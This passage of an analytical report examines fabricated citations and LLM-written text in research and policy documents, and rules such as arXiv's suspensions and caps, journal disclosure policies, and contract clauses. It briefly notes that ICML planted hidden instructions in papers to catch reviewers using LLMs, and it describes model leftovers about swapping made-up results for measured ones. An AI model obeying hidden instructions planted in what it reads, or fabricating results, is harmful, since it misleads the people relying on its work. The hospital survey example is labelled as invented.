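5. Look for corrections on the publisher's page, in later versions, and by searching for the title with words like "retracted" and "withdrawn".

Suppose a briefing states that "seven in ten hospitals now use AI to diagnose patients" and cites a think tank. (The claim and all its details are invented.) The think tank cites a trade magazine, and the magazine cites a survey by a company that sells hospital software. The analyst's notes might look like this:

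| Item | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Numerator | 147 hospitals that "use or plan to use AI" for any purpose |
| Denominator | 210 replies, from 1,200 hospitals asked |
| Date of the data | March 2025 |
| Funder | The software company |
| Corrections | A revised version removes 30 duplicate replies, leaving 117 of 180 |

The corrected share is 65%, which includes hospitals that only plan to use AI, perhaps for scheduling. In response to another survey question, 18 of the 180 hospitals (10%) said they used AI for diagnosis. Hospitals that use AI may have been more likely to reply, though the company's interest in the result doesn't make these answers false.

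The 1,020 hospitals that didn't reply are a bigger problem. Depending on how many of them used AI for diagnosis, the share among all 1,200 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 86.5%. The analyst could write that "in a software company's March 2025 survey, 18 of the 180 hospitals that replied used AI for diagnosis". If the briefing needs a national figure, it will have to come from another source.

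## Which rules keep bad evidence out?

There is no good evidence yet that any current rule reduces the number of false claims in papers or reports. Most leading journals tell authors to disclose LLM use, but almost nobody does. Penalties for citing works that don't exist look more promising, because anyone can check whether a work exists. However, the best-known penalty dates only from May 2026.

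### Disclosure

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields in a standard ranking. In January 2025, about 70% of them had an AI policy: 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 had no policy.

He and Bu then estimated the amount of LLM text in 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount grew at a similar pace in journals with and without a policy. The pattern held within each broad field, and three other detection methods gave similar results.

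This is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% let authors use AI for writing and editing, so a rise in LLM text doesn't mean authors are breaking the rules. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers that take months to publish.

The disclosure figures are worse. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with a policy, which is roughly what we would expect if the policies made no difference, since 70% of journals had one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports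 that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy.

The search missed some disclosures because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals want the statement just before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission form. But Saad and Ting found a disclosure rate of only 0.81% in astronomy papers from 2025, so the true rate is probably still low.

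Authors have little reason to comply with disclosure rules, because disclosing may make a reviewer more suspicious and staying silent carries almost no risk. Many also don't know what counts as AI use. One reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article had used voice recognition software for years because of a disability, and considered it a form of AI but would resent having it grouped with ChatGPT.

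Even if every author disclosed LLM use, readers would learn little from the labels. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that 89% of biomedical papers now show signs of LLM help, nearly all biomedical papers would carry one. It would be more useful to know what the LLM did, since asking it to supply sources is far riskier than asking it to correct grammar.

### What arXiv has tried

The preprint server arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year:

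| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A journal or conference must accept review articles and position papers in computer science, after peer review, before arXiv will consider them |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit clearly unchecked LLM output face a one-year suspension |
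| October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers per calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once |

ArXiv announced the first of these in *Attention Authors* (2025) and blamed a flood of papers that LLMs had made easy to write, but it published no figures on how many reviews were LLM-written. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran the detector Pangram on titles and abstracts. It flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews and position papers from 2025, against 23.3% of other papers, so arXiv was right that the problem was worse among reviews. But reviews and position papers are far less common, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that about 4,800 of them would be flagged for the year, compared with 26,800 other papers. Blocking every review and position paper would therefore have left about 85% of the flagged papers on the server.

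Both counts are probably too high if applied to whole papers. When Elazar and Antoniak checked the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, Pangram flagged only 58% of them. A flagged paper may still be sound.

The rule can also be judged by how much damage a paper can do, not only by counting papers. In Greenberg's study of a muscle disease, four review papers carried 95% of the citation paths that spread a doubtful belief, so a bad review can do more damage than a bad experiment. But a rule that requires peer review would have let those reviews through, because they were already in the journal literature. Peer review is also a poor check on references, since an estimated 85% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints survived it.

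The rule affects AI policy more than most subjects. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2% of papers in arXiv's "Computers and Society" section as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4% in computer vision. Authors can still post these papers once a journal or conference accepts them, and The Decoder reports that the rule exempts research papers on the social impact of technology, so Elazar and Antoniak's warning that arXiv could "censor" half of the section is too strong. The rule usually only delays papers, but people often cite preprints on AI policy because they can't wait for a journal.

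### A year's suspension

The May 2026 penalty targets bad evidence more directly. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from a model, such as an instruction to replace made-up results with measured ones. ArXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program, and readers can report any it misses.

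All co-authors who agreed to be listed share the responsibility. arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration when a paper comes from one with thousands of members. Tay says authors can come back only if a peer-reviewed venue accepts each paper before they post it. By July, Sigurðsson said this condition applied in "a number of cases" and typically ended after three such papers.

No count of suspensions seems to be public, so it's unclear whether the penalty has changed anything. Specialists in research integrity welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on such a scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson worries that detection tools soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt. Some authors may not know about the rule, because Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's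 computer science section, announced it in a thread on X.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether the penalty works. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of fabricated references on several preprint servers up to August 2025. If they repeated the audit for 2027 and the share had fallen on arXiv but not on servers without such a penalty, the penalty would be a likely cause.

### Limits on quantity

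The October 2026 cap concerns moderators' time. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these produced almost 9,000 support tickets, writes Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Dietterich told the journalist Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. (Gault also writes that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, gives that figure for arXiv's AI category alone, which must be right, because growth like that across all of computer science would have far more than doubled the total.)

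In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by about 3% a month on average, so a single month can't show whether the cap slowed them. Support ticket numbers and queue length would better measure whether the cap is helping moderators.

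The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns. Five co-authors can post ten papers a month between them. The cap also doesn't stop someone from posting one bad paper a month, while a careful researcher with three good papers has to wait. Avasthi objects that the pace of science now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

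STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but the organisers worry that people can now write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video tests understanding more directly than a disclosure statement does. STOC 2027 still listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the two previous editions, though there might have been even more without the rules.

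Conferences can also immediately reject papers that contain fabricated references, as ICLR's chairs did for 2026. Losing a place at a major conference gives an author a strong reason to check the next paper's references.

### Commissioned reports and official papers

A government that buys a report has more power over its author than a journal does, because it can withhold payment. Newfoundland and Labrador, which received one of the Deloitte reports with false citations, now requires contractors by contract to disclose AI use. Contractors may comply more often than journal authors, since hiding AI use would break the contract. But a contractor, like a journal author, can disclose using an LLM and still cite a study that doesn't exist.

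A better clause would make the contractor guarantee that every cited work exists and supports the text. It could also require a copy of each source with the relevant passage marked, which takes little extra work if the authors have read their sources. Australia's employment department got back only the last instalment of Deloitte's fee, but a contract could set a larger penalty in advance.

South Africa suspended two officials over its draft AI policy and brought in outside experts. The suspensions may make other officials more careful. The new draft will be the first test of this, and a journalist could repeat News24's check of the references as soon as it is published.

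Parliaments have fewer options, since they want to hear from the public and can't suspend people for faulty citations. An Australian official has advised against rejecting submissions just because they seem AI-written. Committees could instead ask organisations to attach the sources for their main factual claims, and exempt personal letters from this request.

Readers who can't change the rules can still use a checklist. AACODS, which the librarian Jess Tyndall of Flinders University developed for grey literature, has six headings: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. A reader uses them to ask, for example, who wrote a document, whether it describes its methods and whether the author has an interest in the result. Unlike the three-tier scheme that Pizard and colleagues used, the checklist would help an official distinguish a vendor's white paper from a statistical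 office's report.

Readers answer most of a checklist's questions from the document itself, so a false document can score well. Toner-Rodgers's preprint on AI in materials research had an author at MIT, a detailed method, no obvious commercial interest and an important subject. Its main visible weakness was that it had not been peer reviewed, which is also true of thousands of sound preprints. A checklist also works only if people use it, and most of the few people who tried the longer checklist by Pizard and colleagues found it too slow.

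### When screening removes the right answer

Screening can do harm if it removes papers for disagreeing with an accepted answer. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, shows how with a simple model. Many papers address a question with two possible answers, and readers ask an AI to summarise them. The summary gives whichever answer most of the papers give. The model has four quantities:

- *s* is the share of papers whose authors copy an AI's answer without doing any independent work. These papers all give the same answer.
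- *p* is the probability that the AI's answer is right. It is more than one half.
- *q* is the probability that any one of the other, careful papers is right. It is also more than one half, and careful papers make their mistakes independently.
- *r* is the probability that an AI referee accepts a paper that disagrees with the AI's own answer. The referee accepts every paper that agrees.

If the AI is right, the summary is right too. If the AI is wrong, the papers with the right answer are the careful ones that disagree with it, and only a share *r* of those get past the referee. They make up (1 − *s*)*qr* of all the papers written. The accepted papers with the wrong answer make up *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). With a large number of papers, the right answer wins if

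*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8). If the referee accepts all dissenting papers (*r* = 1), the threshold is 1 − 1/1.6, or 0.375, so the summary stays correct as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers copy the AI. If the referee rejects half the dissenting papers (*r* = 0.5), the threshold drops to 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.167.

For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 papers copy an AI that is wrong. Of the 750 careful papers, 600 are right and 150 are wrong. Without screening, the right answer wins by 600 to 400. If the referee rejects half of the papers that disagree with the AI, the wrong answer wins by 400 to 300. If *r* falls below 0.25, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when nobody copies it.

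Above the threshold, the summary is right only as often as the AI is, which is *p*, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistakes. Kuhle proposes summarising preprints that no referee has screened, which restores *r* to 1. He criticises arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers because it reintroduces screening by referees. But he concedes that a preprint server is exposed to large numbers of AI-written papers. In this example, no rule for accepting dissent will help if more than 37.5% of papers copy the AI.

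The model shows how screening could go wrong, but nobody has measured *r* for real reviewers. It also assumes that the referee is no better at recognising correct dissent than incorrect. A referee who weighs the evidence would do much less harm. In the model, only the treatment of correct dissent affects the threshold, because dissent is always correct when the AI is wrong. If a referee accepted 90% of correct dissent, the threshold would be 0.342, almost as high as with no screening.

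The objection is also much weaker against a check on references, which doesn't depend on a paper's conclusion. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 papers copy an AI that is wrong, and that 400 of the 500 careful papers are right and 100 are wrong. Wrong papers then outnumber right ones by 600 to 400. If a reference check removes half of the copied papers, because their references also came from the AI, and 5% of the careful ones, 380 right papers remain against 345 wrong ones, and the summary is correct. These rates are invented, but they show that screening can protect dissent if it removes more copied work than careful work.

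### Newcomers and second-language writers

Kuhle's paper also has a model of readers, which explains why unknown authors are worse off when papers are easier to write. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and trusting a false one is worth −2. If the time needed to check a paper is worth 0.2, readers should ignore authors whose reputation is below 20%, trust those at 90% or above, and check everyone in between. As papers multiply, readers' time becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. When the time for a check is worth 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds they check nobody, and trust or ignore each paper based only on its author's reputation.

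Kuhle cites an experiment that suggests how much names matter to referees. When a paper carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 48% when the same paper was anonymous and 65% when it carried only the name of a junior co-author.

ArXiv's endorsement rule adds to this disadvantage, because a researcher at a small institution may not know anyone who can vouch for them. The rule probably stops some people who submit LLM-written papers in bulk, but it selects people by whom they know. The process could also reverse. In Kuhle's model, if AI reduced the work of checking papers faster than the work of writing them, readers would check more authors, both unknown and famous.

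Second-language writers have more to lose from rules about LLM use itself. He and Bu found that LLM text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries, where authors have the most to gain from help with their English. If reviewers distrust papers that disclose AI use, the harm will fall mostly on honest authors from those countries. Some detectors also wrongly flag second-language writing far more often than native speakers' writing.

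A penalty for fabricated references would also affect newcomers more than most, because senior authors whose papers cite nonexistent works had published less than their peers before 2023. But newcomers can avoid this penalty by checking their references, whereas people whose first language isn't English can't change that.

### Banning LLMs or punishing errors

To enforce a ban on LLM use, an editor has to show how somebody wrote a text, which can be hard. ICML used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its ban, but far more reviewers later admitted breaking it than the instructions had exposed. An editor who punishes errors instead has to show only that the cited work doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, and the author can dispute the finding by producing the source.

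A ban would also remove a lot of accurate work, and it would not prevent human mistakes such as the misquotations that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers, mostly from before LLMs were widely used. A ban makes more sense where the use itself does harm, for example when a reviewer uploads a confidential manuscript to a chatbot.

ArXiv's code of conduct already takes the second approach. Each author "takes full responsibility for all its contents", Dietterich wrote in a statement quoted by Research Information, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The May 2026 penalty is narrower, because it requires proof that an LLM was involved. A fabricated reference doesn't always prove this, since people also copy false entries from Google Scholar. It would be simpler to penalise any author who cites a nonexistent work, with a correction for one bad reference and a suspension for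 many. ArXiv would then not have to argue about who or what invented the reference.

Penalties for errors work only if somebody finds the errors. Software can flag most citations to works that don't exist, though it also gives many false warnings, but a person has to read the source to be sure that it supports a claim. A rule that punishes only citations to nonexistent works may therefore lead authors to replace a fake reference with a real one that they haven't read. A company can also survey its own customers, report the result accurately and cite it correctly in a submission to a regulator without breaking any of these rules.
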